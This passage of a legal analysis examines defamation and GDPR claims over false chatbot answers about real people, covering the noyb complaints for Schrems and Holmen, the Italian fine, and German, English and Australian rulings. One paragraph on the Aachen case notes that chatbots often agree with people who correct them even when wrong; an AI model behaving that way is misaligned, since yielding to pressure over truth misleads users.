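Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three of the five justices in the majority, also relied on the small audience. The subscribers had agreed not to pass the report on, so he saw no strong public interest in protecting its circulation. He thought liability was unlikely to deter a business that sells reports for profit, and that credit agencies already have a commercial reason to be accurate. The other two justices reached the same result without relying on the limited circulation, so the subject of the report probably mattered more than the number of readers.

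Still, limited circulation helped the plaintiff in *Greenmoss*, so an AI company that stresses that only one person saw an answer may be helping the plaintiff argue that the matter was private. The comparison is limited because chatbot users are generally free to share what they read. Having a single reader also did not help Walters on this point. A false statement that someone is behind on their rent would fit *Greenmoss* better than a false statement that they embezzled from a campaign group.

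When damages are presumed, a plaintiff does not have to prove how much harm a publication did, but must still prove that the publication happened. The majority in Ramirez's case made this point when the plaintiffs compared their files to the kind of libel a person can sue over without proving loss.

### What a single answer might be worth

Eugene Volokh writes in *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that most states allow a libel claim without proof of a specific financial loss. When the First Amendment requires a private plaintiff to show actual harm, damage to reputation that causes emotional distress can be enough.

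Volokh expects an accusation shown to one user to do limited damage, perhaps too little to justify a lawsuit, unless that user is deciding whether to hire or do business with the accused person. The damage could be greater if the company's logs show that other users received the accusation, or if the first user repeats it. In most states, the original speaker is liable for harm from repetition that was reasonably foreseeable. Under the Restatement, courts should consider the "known tendency of human beings to repeat discreditable statements about their neighbors", and whether the speaker indicated that the information should go no further.

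Dun & Bradstreet's contracts required subscribers to keep its reports private. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is not an instruction to keep its answers private, so an AI company would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen users repeating them. A rule against sharing answers would strengthen that argument, but it would also make the company's position more like that of Dun & Bradstreet, which lost its case.

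### Three versions of the same accusation

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and it falsely replies that she was convicted of fraud. If the employer read and understood the accusation, the applicant has suffered a concrete harm, even if she gets the job. *Fernandez* does not require the employer to have believed it, whereas Cason counted Riehl's disbelief against Walters. The applicant would still have to prove fault, and her chance of presumed damages would depend largely on whether a court considered her supposed conviction a matter of public concern.

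If she is the only person who reads the answer, none of the three decisions gives her a defamation claim. Thomas thought it was common sense that a letter calling someone a possible terrorist harms the person who opens it. She might also argue that knowing what others could see has caused her distress, an argument the majority left open. That might get her into federal court, but she would still need a legal claim that does not require publication.

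The hardest case is a model that would accuse a person if someone asked about her, when nobody has. Her claim is weaker in one respect than those of the 6,332 class members, because TransUnion had at least created the alerts, while the model has not yet generated any text about her. But Kagan's objection applies here too, because the company running the chatbot has already decided to answer whoever asks, whereas the writer of a letter in a drawer must still decide to send it.

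The risk depends on how often an ordinary question produces the accusation and how many people ask it. Suppose the accusation appears in 5 percent of answers, and each answer is independent. If forty people ask about her in a year, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. If only two people ask, it is about 10 percent. She can estimate the rate by running the prompt many times, but only the company is likely to know how many people have asked.

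Even the 87 percent might not be enough for damages. The U.S. Supreme Court would not rely on a general likelihood that creditors had received the alerts when the plaintiffs could have looked for direct evidence, and a judge could likewise tell the applicant to request the chatbot's logs. Under this approach, a model's tendency to state a falsehood is not itself a harm that supports damages in federal court. It could support a request for an injunction if the applicant showed that someone was likely to ask the chatbot soon and receive the accusation, though a court could still refuse.

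Credit files differ most clearly from chatbot answers in how they are stored and corrected. A credit agency stores a statement and sends it to an identified customer, which is why the parties could agree on a figure of exactly 1,853. TransUnion could also remove the alert from Ramirez's file. A model generates its answer on demand, and there may be no single entry to delete (whether a model stores personal data at all is disputed). An AI company that kept its logs could send a correction to everyone who had received the accusation, as Dun & Bradstreet did, but it would still have to stop the model from producing the accusation again when someone asked about the applicant in slightly different words.

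## The noyb complaints and false answers as personal data

If a job applicant is the only person who sees a chatbot's false answer about her, she needs a legal claim that does not depend on publication. In Europe, she may have one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. It gives people rights over information about them, including the right to have a mistake corrected even if no one else has seen it.

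A Vienna non-profit called noyb, short for "none of your business", is testing these rights against chatbots. Its founder, Max Schrems, is an Austrian lawyer whose court cases ended two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. The group has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false answers, one about a date of birth and the other about a murder that never happened.

### A birthday that OpenAI said it could not correct

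In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of someone it described only as a public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date when asked about his birthday, instead of replying that it did not have the information.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to correct it. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but this would also have blocked everything else about him. Schrems had also asked for a copy of the data OpenAI held on him, but the German site datenschutz notizen reports that he received only his account information, with nothing from the training data or stored chats. OpenAI wrote to him again that June,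 but noyb noted in its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that the reply still seemed incomplete.

In its complaint, noyb asked the regulator to investigate how OpenAI ensures that personal data are accurate, to order OpenAI to answer Schrems's request for a copy of his data, and to fine the company. A wrong birthday doesn't damage anyone's reputation, so Schrems could not have sued for defamation however many people had read it. His case is therefore a fairly clear test of whether the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to a chatbot's answers.

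### "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?"

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT about himself to see whether it had any information about him. The answer said he had "gained attention due to a tragic event". Two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had supposedly been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. He had supposedly been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and was serving 21 years in prison.

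Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but Trondheim is his home town and he does have three sons. The gap between their ages is close to the one in the answer, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* points out that nobody has explained how the true details got into the answer. Some could be chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a plausible setting for a story about a man with a Norwegian name. The explanation makes little difference to Holmen, because a neighbour who read the answer would recognise him either way and would be more inclined to believe the rest because the family details were right. Holmen said he was afraid someone might think there is "no smoke without fire".

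He wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. His complaint followed on 20 March 2025.

A defamation claim would fail here because Holmen asked the question himself and there is no sign that anyone else saw the answer before he complained. The complaint repeatedly calls the output defamatory, which is fair given its content, but the harm it describes to his private life depends on whether someone reproduced the answer or it "somehow leaked in his community". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court refused damages for a similar risk from credit files that had not been sent to anyone.

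### Why the GDPR does not need a second reader

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information does not have to be true. If it did, the right to correct false data would never apply. An answer that gives Holmen's full name and home town clearly relates to him.

The same article defines processing as almost anything a company might do with personal data, including collecting, storing, altering, using and disclosing it. Disclosure is only one of these, so a company can process data without disclosing it. OpenAI processes Holmen's personal data when its system generates and displays an answer about him, even if he is the only person who sees it.

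Under the GDPR, responsibility falls mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how the data are processed. OpenAI's argument in *Walters* that the user was the author of the output is therefore less useful here. A private person who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is usually exempt from the GDPR, but according to the law's preamble, the exemption does not extend to companies that supply the means of processing. An employer who looks up an applicant is not exempt and may have duties alongside OpenAI's.

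Holmen's complaint rests entirely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purposes for which they process it. The words "reasonable" and "purposes" leave OpenAI some room to argue, since not every error violates the principle.

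Article 16 gives the data subject a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 adds a right to have data erased in some circumstances. Article 15 gives a right to a copy of the data and to information about where the data came from and who has received them.

That last right could be very useful to someone who suspects that other people have seen a false answer. In the United States, Starbuck will probably need a court's help to search Google's logs for readers. The EU Court of Justice held in January 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, that a person can normally demand the identities of those who received their data, not just a description such as "business customers". On a literal reading, a ChatGPT user who received an answer about Holmen is a recipient. OpenAI would surely object that its users have privacy rights too, and that it should not have to search billions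 of chats. It might disclose only how many people received the answer, but that would still be more information than Starbuck has.

### What noyb wants OpenAI to do

Holmen's complaint asks Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about him. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The complaint also asks for a temporary limit on processing his data during the investigation and suggests a fine. One heading mentions notifying everyone who received the output, but the paragraph under it does not discuss this.

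Deleting the output is easy if it means deleting a saved conversation, but it is harder to stop the system from generating the murder story again. The chat with the story still existed when noyb filed the complaint, and it clearly counts as stored personal data.

In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agreed that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, now that it looked people up on the web when asked who they were.

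Web search gives the model text to work from, as Riehl did when he pasted in the complaint. But it does not change the model, so the old answer could come back if a user turns search off or a business runs the same model without it. Search results can also introduce new errors, as Wolf River Electric's customers may have found.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its methods to Italy's data protection authority, which had been investigating ChatGPT since March 2023. In April 2023 the authority had told OpenAI to offer people a way to correct false information about themselves, or to have it erased where correction was technically impossible. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said it tried to correct the mistake where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and if that did not work, it filtered the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

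This is hard to reconcile with what it told Schrems about his birthday at around the same time. Both accounts could be true if "where possible" excluded his case, but a date of birth seems about as simple a correction as anyone could request.

Schrems is a public figure, so filtering him out of ChatGPT altogether would deprive users of accurate information about his work, whereas hardly anyone would miss answers about Holmen. A filter may suit Holmen better than the correction noyb requested, because a model trained to answer accurately about him would have to learn either to state true facts about a private family or to reply that it has no information. Most people in his position would presumably choose the second.

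The group objects that filters leave the false data inside the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps to itself as much as data it shares. It adds that ChatGPT uses conversations for further training by default, so the murder story may have entered the training data. On this view, Holmen can be certain the story is gone only if OpenAI retrains the entire model.

The argument has a weakness, because the model produced the story before any such conversation existed. If the story was never in the original training data, removing every mention of Holmen and retraining would not stop the next model from inventing another crime for him, and might make an invention more likely. OpenAI told the Italian regulator that it tried to have its models learn only from information that appears repeatedly on the web, partly to keep ordinary people's details out. A model trained that way has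 little information about an ordinary person, so it may invent an answer unless it has also learned to decline the question. OpenAI said its models were trained to refuse requests for private information, except about public figures. That safeguard failed in Holmen's case, and the answer described a private man as known throughout Norway.

### Is a prediction capable of being inaccurate?

OpenAI told the Italian regulator that no language model can be fully accurate and that people should not rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source. It said it was improving accuracy because this makes ChatGPT more useful, and it cited a November 2023 study in which its models hallucinated less than those behind other major chatbots.

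This argument has some legal support. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script, the EU Court of Justice said that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. A wrong answer in an exam is accurate data about what the candidate knew that day. A chatbot company could argue that its output accurately records which words the model calculated to be likely, and was never meant as a statement about Holmen.

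That might work for a researcher studying the model, but Holmen had asked who he was. Accuracy also seems to make ChatGPT more useful only if users rely on its answers. Some predictions about people can be accurate whatever happens, because they are presented as predictions. A company can accurately record that someone has a 30 percent chance of moving house this year, even if they don't move. ChatGPT told Holmen that he had been sentenced to prison, without giving a probability.

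European regulators considered the point in a taskforce on ChatGPT, which they set up in April 2023 through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit. According to Garante Privacy's summary of the taskforce's May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train its model and not necessarily to provide accurate information, but thought users were likely to take the answers as accurate anyway. It said OpenAI should therefore explain how ChatGPT generates text and how unreliable the result can be. This explanation would satisfy the GDPR's transparency principle but would not release the company from the accuracy principle. The taskforce also wrote that technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to comply with the GDPR.

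Disclaimers therefore protect OpenAI less in Europe than they did in *Walters*. They can change how a reader understands an answer, but the accuracy principle concerns whether the data are correct. One of noyb's lawyers said that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". In its complaint, noyb even treats OpenAI's warnings as an admission that the company's model cannot comply, much as Walters tried to use them against the company.

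That goes too far, because a company can admit that its product makes mistakes and still take every reasonable step to correct them. The taskforce's views were preliminary, and it did not say what steps would be enough. Maartje de Graaf, the lawyer who worked on Schrems's complaint, took the strictest position, arguing that a system that cannot produce accurate results should not be used to generate data about individuals. Applied literally, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about people, and a regulator would probably hesitate to order that.

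The argument is much stronger once the person has complained. Before Holmen wrote to OpenAI, the company could say it had taken general precautions and had no reason to know about his case. Afterwards, it knew of a specific false statement about a named man, and it had told a regulator that it could filter such statements out. A template reply does little to correct the statement. In Starbuck's case, notice is only evidence of actual malice, but the GDPR makes correction a duty in itself.

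### Does the model contain personal data?

OpenAI's more technical defence is that it has nothing to correct. It told the Italian regulator that ChatGPT is not built on a database but consists of strings of numbers and code that link each word to a likely next one. It argued that once training text has been broken into tokens, the data in it should be regarded as "dematerialised".

Hamburg's data protection authority published a careful version of this argument in a July 2024 discussion paper, which starts from how a model handles a name. Training splits the name into fragments, and the model keeps only numerical relationships between those fragments and many others. No fragment refers to a particular person, and the model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could open. The model can produce a correct statement about someone without having stored it, because it assembles the text afresh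 each time. Researchers have extracted pieces of training text from models, but the authority thought this usually took disproportionate effort. It concluded that merely storing a model is not processing personal data, and that nobody can demand the correction or erasure of the model itself.

But the same paper says that a chatbot is more than its model, and that users' questions and the chatbot's answers can contain personal data. People's rights to access, correction and erasure apply to that data. So even on the view most favourable to OpenAI, Holmen could object to the answer on his screen.

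In December 2024, responding to a request from the Irish regulator, the EDPB rejected the idea that models never contain personal data. *Opinion 28/2024* calls for a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that somebody could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. The company has to document why its model meets this test. If the company trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can go as far as ordering it to erase the model.

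Holmen's case doesn't fit this test well, because the test is about information in the training data and, as far as anyone knows, the murder story wasn't there. His home town and the fact that he has three sons may have been. These true details are therefore the best evidence that the model contains personal data about him, while the murder story he wants removed may exist only when someone asks the question.

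The dispute over whether the model itself contains personal data matters less to Holmen than to noyb, because a regulator could order OpenAI to stop generating the story either way. If the Hamburg authority is right, OpenAI can meet its obligations with a reliable output filter. If the model does contain Holmen's data, a regulator could require changes to the model, which would support noyb's objection to hiding data that remain in the system. The dispute would make a real difference to someone nobody has yet asked the chatbot about, because there is no output to correct and the claim would have to concern the model alone.

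### Compensation for distress

The group did not seek money for either man, and a data protection regulator could not have awarded it. Article 82 of the GDPR allows people to claim compensation in court for "material or non-material damage," including distress, caused by a violation.

The leading case, *Österreichische Post* (2023), has a lot in common with Holmen's. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data so it could help parties target their mailings. The service concluded that one man probably had a high affinity with a particular party. He had not agreed to this and felt insulted, so he sued for €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The postal service had not shared the estimate with anyone.

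The EU Court of Justice required a violation of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A violation alone is not enough, so the man had to show that he had suffered damage. But the judges rejected an Austrian rule that the distress must reach a certain level of seriousness. National courts decide the amount of compensation, but they can't make claims excessively difficult. The judges did not treat the lack of any outside recipient as a bar to the claim, although an American court would have in a libel case.

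Later rulings deal with the fear that other people will see the data. After hackers published the tax records of millions of Bulgarians, the same court held in December 2023 that fear of misuse can itself be damage, provided it is well founded. A month later, it considered a case in which the electronics shop MediaMarktSaturn had given one customer's paperwork to another by mistake. Staff got it back within about half an hour, and nobody had read it. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation.

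In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The judges confirmed that worry or annoyance, including worry about one's reputation, can count as damage if the person proves both the feelings and their negative consequences.

Holmen could claim for the shock of reading the false story that he had murdered his children, and for his fear that people in Trondheim might see it. The shock didn't depend on anyone else reading the story. If OpenAI's logs contained no other queries about him, and ChatGPT no longer produced the story, a court might well find the fear hypothetical, as in the MediaMarktSaturn case. If the logs contained queries about him from three neighbours, he would have a much better claim, and probably one in defamation too.

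He would have difficulty proving that a violation caused his shock, because the shock came from the first answer and OpenAI's most obvious failure, its template reply, came later. To recover damages for the shock, he would have to show that OpenAI was already violating the accuracy principle when he typed his question. The burden of proof would help him. Article 5 requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, and in the Bulgarian case the judges required the controller to prove that its security was adequate. A national court could apply the same reasoning to accuracy, and OpenAI might then have to provide the kind of expert evidence that Walters lacked in Georgia.

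Any award would probably be small, because GDPR compensation covers only the harm and adds nothing as punishment. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for people who had only lost control of their data when strangers harvested phone numbers and profiles from Facebook. A false murder accusation would deserve more, but perhaps not enough to pay a lawyer, which is one reason people take such problems to a regulator.

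### Both complaints go to Ireland

Regulators in Austria and Norway received the two complaints, but neither regulator is leading the case. Under the EU's one-stop-shop arrangement, a company deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its EU base. OpenAI's base is in Dublin, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it for this purpose on 15 February 2024.

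Holmen's lawyers tried to avoid this by filing only against OpenAI's American company and arguing that the staff in Dublin had no real say over the model. The Irish company's address was in a shared building that offers new businesses reduced rent. A LinkedIn search found 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. The complaint says the office was probably a formality, intended to bring OpenAI under the "protection by inaction" of the Irish regulator.

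It did not work. According to noyb's log, the Irish regulator was leading the Norwegian case by 30 June 2025. The log has no later entry and still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. In the Austrian case, the Austrian regulator first tried to settle the complaint and warned that it would send it to Ireland if that failed. In September 2024 it decided that the matter was not for Austria alone, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, its list of AI cases, still showed that complaint as pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after Schrems objected to the chatbot's false answers about his birthday.

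The Irish regulator must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and they can object. As of early December 2026, no draft appears to have become public.

### A €15 million fine that was not about false answers

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted much faster. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT produced false information about individuals. Twelve days later it suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign.

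The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to notify it of a data breach, launching ChatGPT without establishing a legal basis for the training, giving people too little information, having no age checks, and mishandling an earlier information campaign. It had also charged OpenAI with breaking the accuracy principle but did not rule on that charge, so the fine was not a penalty for hallucinations.

The reason was again the one-stop shop. The Garante thought it could still punish violations that had ended before OpenAI acquired its Irish base. But ChatGPT was still producing false answers, and OpenAI was still working on the problem, so the Garante classed the false answers as a continuing violation and ordered the file sent to Ireland.

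OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case in February 2024, because under EDPB guidance, when a company changes its base, any investigation that has not reached a final decision moves too. She saw no legal basis for separating finished violations from continuing ones. Separating them would also mean deciding what kind of violation had occurred before knowing which regulator had the power to decide that.

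She did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land reports, stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls this a procedural defeat for the regulator that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true financially, but the court did not decide whether the Garante was right. Colla ordered each side to bear its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

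Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's enforcement record after the judgment as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". As of late November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed nothing after the annulment, though an appeal could have gone unreported. The fine never covered the accuracy charge, so the annulment did not resolve it. The Garante had referred that charge to the Irish regulator, which also has the complaints about Schrems's birthday and Holmen's false murder conviction.

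## How courts in Germany, England and Australia treat small audiences

German civil courts have ruled on false AI answers within weeks or months, while the complaints about Schrems's birthday and Holmen's supposed murders are still pending in Dublin. The German claimants wanted injunctions, and their success has not depended on how many people had read the answer. English and Australian law also treats one reader as enough for publication. But a claimant in England or most of Australia must also prove serious harm to reputation, which is difficult if the only reader was a stranger.

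### Campact v. xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users of X publicly from its own account. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of institutions that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, supposedly because a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact is in fact funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

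Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued an injunction against xAI on 23 September, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the statement could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show this.

The order attributes the statement to xAI in two sentences. xAI must answer for what appears on the account because it operates it, and by presenting the statement there it at least adopted it as its own. German courts normally apply adoption to a website that visibly takes responsibility for other people's content. The judges do not explain whose statement it was before xAI adopted it. They also saw no reason to think that X users discount posts because an AI wrote them. Grok's output described its statements as based on facts, so users would if anything trust them more.

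It mattered that the reply was public. The court had jurisdiction over xAI because the post appeared in a German-language thread and addressed German users, and it skipped a hearing partly because the post was still online. Presenting a statement on an account is also a public act. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that Campact learned of the statement because anyone could read the exchange. If the answer had appeared in a private chat, Campact might never have found out, and its lawyers would have needed another way to argue that xAI had adopted the statement.

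The injunction was provisional. When heise online reported on it, xAI could still challenge it and the main proceedings were pending. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The order is a fairly weak precedent for private answers because xAI said nothing about the facts and the court's reasoning was so short.

### Google's own words

The reasoning in the Munich ruling on AI Overviews does not depend on a public account. Two related publishing companies sued Google after someone searched for their online shop with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, including subscription traps, and linked the publishers to businesses they had nothing to do with.

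Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under German case law, an ordinary search engine has to act only once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) refused to extend that protection to the summary, which had its own wording and structure and contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so the statement was Google's. The judges also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims that did not appear there.

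This reasoning fits a private chatbot answer quite well. OpenAI also controls the system that composes the text, and no website had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement.

Google's lawyers said users know they should check AI summaries against the links. The judges compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, where a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Judge Cason, by contrast, had treated a reader's need to verify the answer as a reason to rule for OpenAI.

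The publishers needed little evidence of an audience. They relied on copies of two January searches that one man had emailed to another, and on a printout of a third search in February. The court did not consider in its judgment who else had seen the summaries. By the time of the ruling the text had changed, and newer versions included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business. Google argued that there was therefore no risk of repetition. The judges replied that Google had not given a binding undertaking, backed by a penalty, and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the old claims again. Variation between answers makes it harder for an American plaintiff to prove who read what, but here it helped the publishers, because a company cannot easily promise that a false answer is gone if it can't predict what its system will produce next.

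### The doctor and his colleague

A case in Aachen comes closest to a German ruling on an answer with one reader. On 28 August 2026 a colleague alerted a doctor, who had until recently headed a department at a university hospital, to a Google search for his name and the word "Freistellung" (suspension from work). The search led to an answer in AI Mode, the part of Google Search where an AI writes full replies (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The answer described the doctor harassing his secretary on a business trip, losing his job and receiving a suspended sentence for sexual coercion (Schebitz 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*). The software had apparently confused him with another former senior member of staff at the same hospital. The newspaper articles linked in the answer did not name the doctor.

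The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either. On 24 September, the Aachen regional court prohibited three versions of the text without hearing Google first.

The colleague is the only outside reader mentioned in the published accounts. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports that the court considered the case urgent because an unlimited number of people could retrieve the claims. Justice Kagan made a similar point about who might later read TransUnion's unsent credit reports, but those plaintiffs wanted damages for what had already happened, whereas the doctor wanted Google to stop.

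Part of the court's reasoning is doubtful. It said that Google could easily have checked the claims by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have answered that the claims were false. But chatbots often agree with people who correct them, even when those people are wrong, so the AI might have given the same answer if the claims were true. Checking whether the linked articles named the doctor would have been a better test, and the Munich judges had suggested that kind of comparison.

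Businesses have also been held responsible for chatbots they did not build. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had credited its directors with specialist titles they did not have. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, giving the chatbot only correct data would not have excused the clinic. But that was an unfair-competition case about misleading customers, and the court allowed a further appeal. Liability still requires a false answer. Surgeons who objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement lost in Frankfurt in September 2025 because the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*.

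No German court appears to have ruled on an answer in a private chat. German law generally requires a statement to reach only one outsider, so a claimant would have a good chance of an injunction if one other person read the answer. A claimant who was the only reader would have a harder case, though perhaps not a hopeless one. Under the Munich judgment, a claim can be brought against anyone whose conduct gives reason to fear a violation, which might cover a chatbot likely to repeat the accusation to someone else. Compensation is harder to get than an injunction because German courts award it for an injury to personality rights only if the injury is serious and cannot be remedied any other way. They also consider how widely the statement spread.

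### Five readers in England

In England, communicating a defamatory statement to a single clerk would still count as publication, as Lord Esher held in 1891. But judges will now stop a case if too little is at stake.

The leading example is *Jameel v Dow Jones*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2005. The *Wall Street Journal*'s website had published an article with a link to a list of supposed early donors to al-Qaeda. The list named Yousef Jameel, a Saudi businessman, but only five subscribers in England had opened it. Three were Jameel's lawyers or associates, and the other two did not know him.

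Dow Jones had published the list to those five people, and the law presumed that the publication had caused some damage. The judges nevertheless ended the case as an abuse of the court's process. They thought a long trial about whether Jameel had funded terrorists was not worthwhile, because even if he won, he would receive very little money and hardly any vindication.

Parliament then added a harm requirement in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, under which a statement is not defamatory unless its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A business must also show actual or likely serious financial loss. Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts would therefore be central to a claim in England, whereas they mainly strengthen its claim in Minnesota.

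In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that section 1 requires a claimant to prove serious harm as a fact. That harm depends on both what the words mean and their actual effect on the people who read them. Bruno Lachaux had sued over newspaper articles that reported his former wife's allegations of abuse. Lord Sumption agreed with the publishers and rejected Lachaux's argument that section 1 only required words with a tendency to cause serious harm.

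Lachaux still won, although he produced no witness who said they now thought less of him. The trial judge was entitled to infer serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the papers' large circulation, and the likelihood that readers included people who knew him or would meet him later. A person accused in a private chat can rely on the gravity of the accusation without having wide circulation to support the inference.

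A small audience does not rule out a substantial claim. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), Mr Justice Nicklin wrote that when few people have received a statement, their identity is likely to matter more than their number. Before the 2013 Act, the New Zealand cricketer Chris Cairns won £90,000 over a tweet accusing him of match-fixing, which only about 65 people were thought to have seen at first. The Court of Appeal upheld the award, partly because such stories spread. A claimant could make the same argument about a chatbot answer, but would need some sign that the user had repeated it.

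### A stranger and an employer

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a nurse in Leeds was dismissed for stealing drugs from patients. The user is a student in Cornwall who has never heard of her, was testing the chatbot with names from a hospital website, and soon forgets the answer. The accusation has been published, because one person other than the nurse has read and understood it. It is about as serious as an accusation against a nurse can be, but nobody treats her differently, and the student is unlikely ever to meet her. She would almost certainly fail the serious harm test in section 1, and if she passed, the company could cite *Jameel*.

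Now suppose the user is a hospital manager considering her for a job, who reads the same words and removes her from the shortlist. That would probably be serious harm, even with a single reader, because this reader controlled something she needed. Since applicants are rejected for many reasons, she would want the manager's evidence or a copy of the chat to show that the answer caused the rejection. If the manager had telephoned her old hospital, learned the truth and hired her, she would again have very little to complain about.

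Nataly Tedone reaches a similar conclusion about *Walters* on the media-law blog Inforrm. She writes that a claimant may struggle to show serious harm when the only reader does not believe the statement, and that variation between answers makes the harm harder to assess. *Lachaux* allowed a judge to consider all the readers of an article together. It is less clear that a judge could add up the harm from separate answers if a thousand users each got a slightly different accusation and no single answer caused serious harm.

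The nurse would also have to show that the AI company was the publisher, which Tedone considers one of the hardest questions in this area. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the extracts in its search results, because software had produced them without human input. An AI company would cite that case, but those extracts came from someone else's web page. The Munich court's distinction between finding a statement and composing one seems just as sensible in English law.

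### Brian Hood and the Australian rules

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, made what may have been the first threat of a defamation suit over ChatGPT. He had once worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank and had alerted the authorities to bribes paid to foreign officials. In 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the guilty parties and saying he had gone to prison, though he had never been charged.

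In March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, a formal complaint that Australian law requires before a defamation suit to give the publisher a chance to make amends. One of the lawyers, James Naughton, told Reuters that Hood might claim more than A$200,000, but Naughton did not know how many people had seen the answer. Hood never took the case to court, so no judge decided whether enough people had seen it to support a defamation claim. By late 2024 ChatGPT was cutting off replies that would have contained his name.

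The mayor would have had to prove serious harm. Since July 2021, New South Wales, Victoria and most other parts of Australia have made serious harm an element of defamation, closely following English law, and judges can decide before trial whether it has been proved. An elected mayor has a decent argument that it matters if a voter believes he went to jail for bribery. He would still have needed some of the people who contacted him to say what they had thought, and someone who rings the mayor to warn him about a false answer probably did not believe it.

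Australian judges had been stopping trivial claims before that. In *Bleyer v Google* (2014), a man sued over search results but could point to only three people who had read them, and a New South Wales judge halted the case because the cost was out of proportion to what he could win. *Rader v Haines* (2022) concerned an email sent to a man's parents in England. The New South Wales Court of Appeal applied the English test and found no serious harm because, although parents are important readers, they knew their son well enough to make up their own minds.

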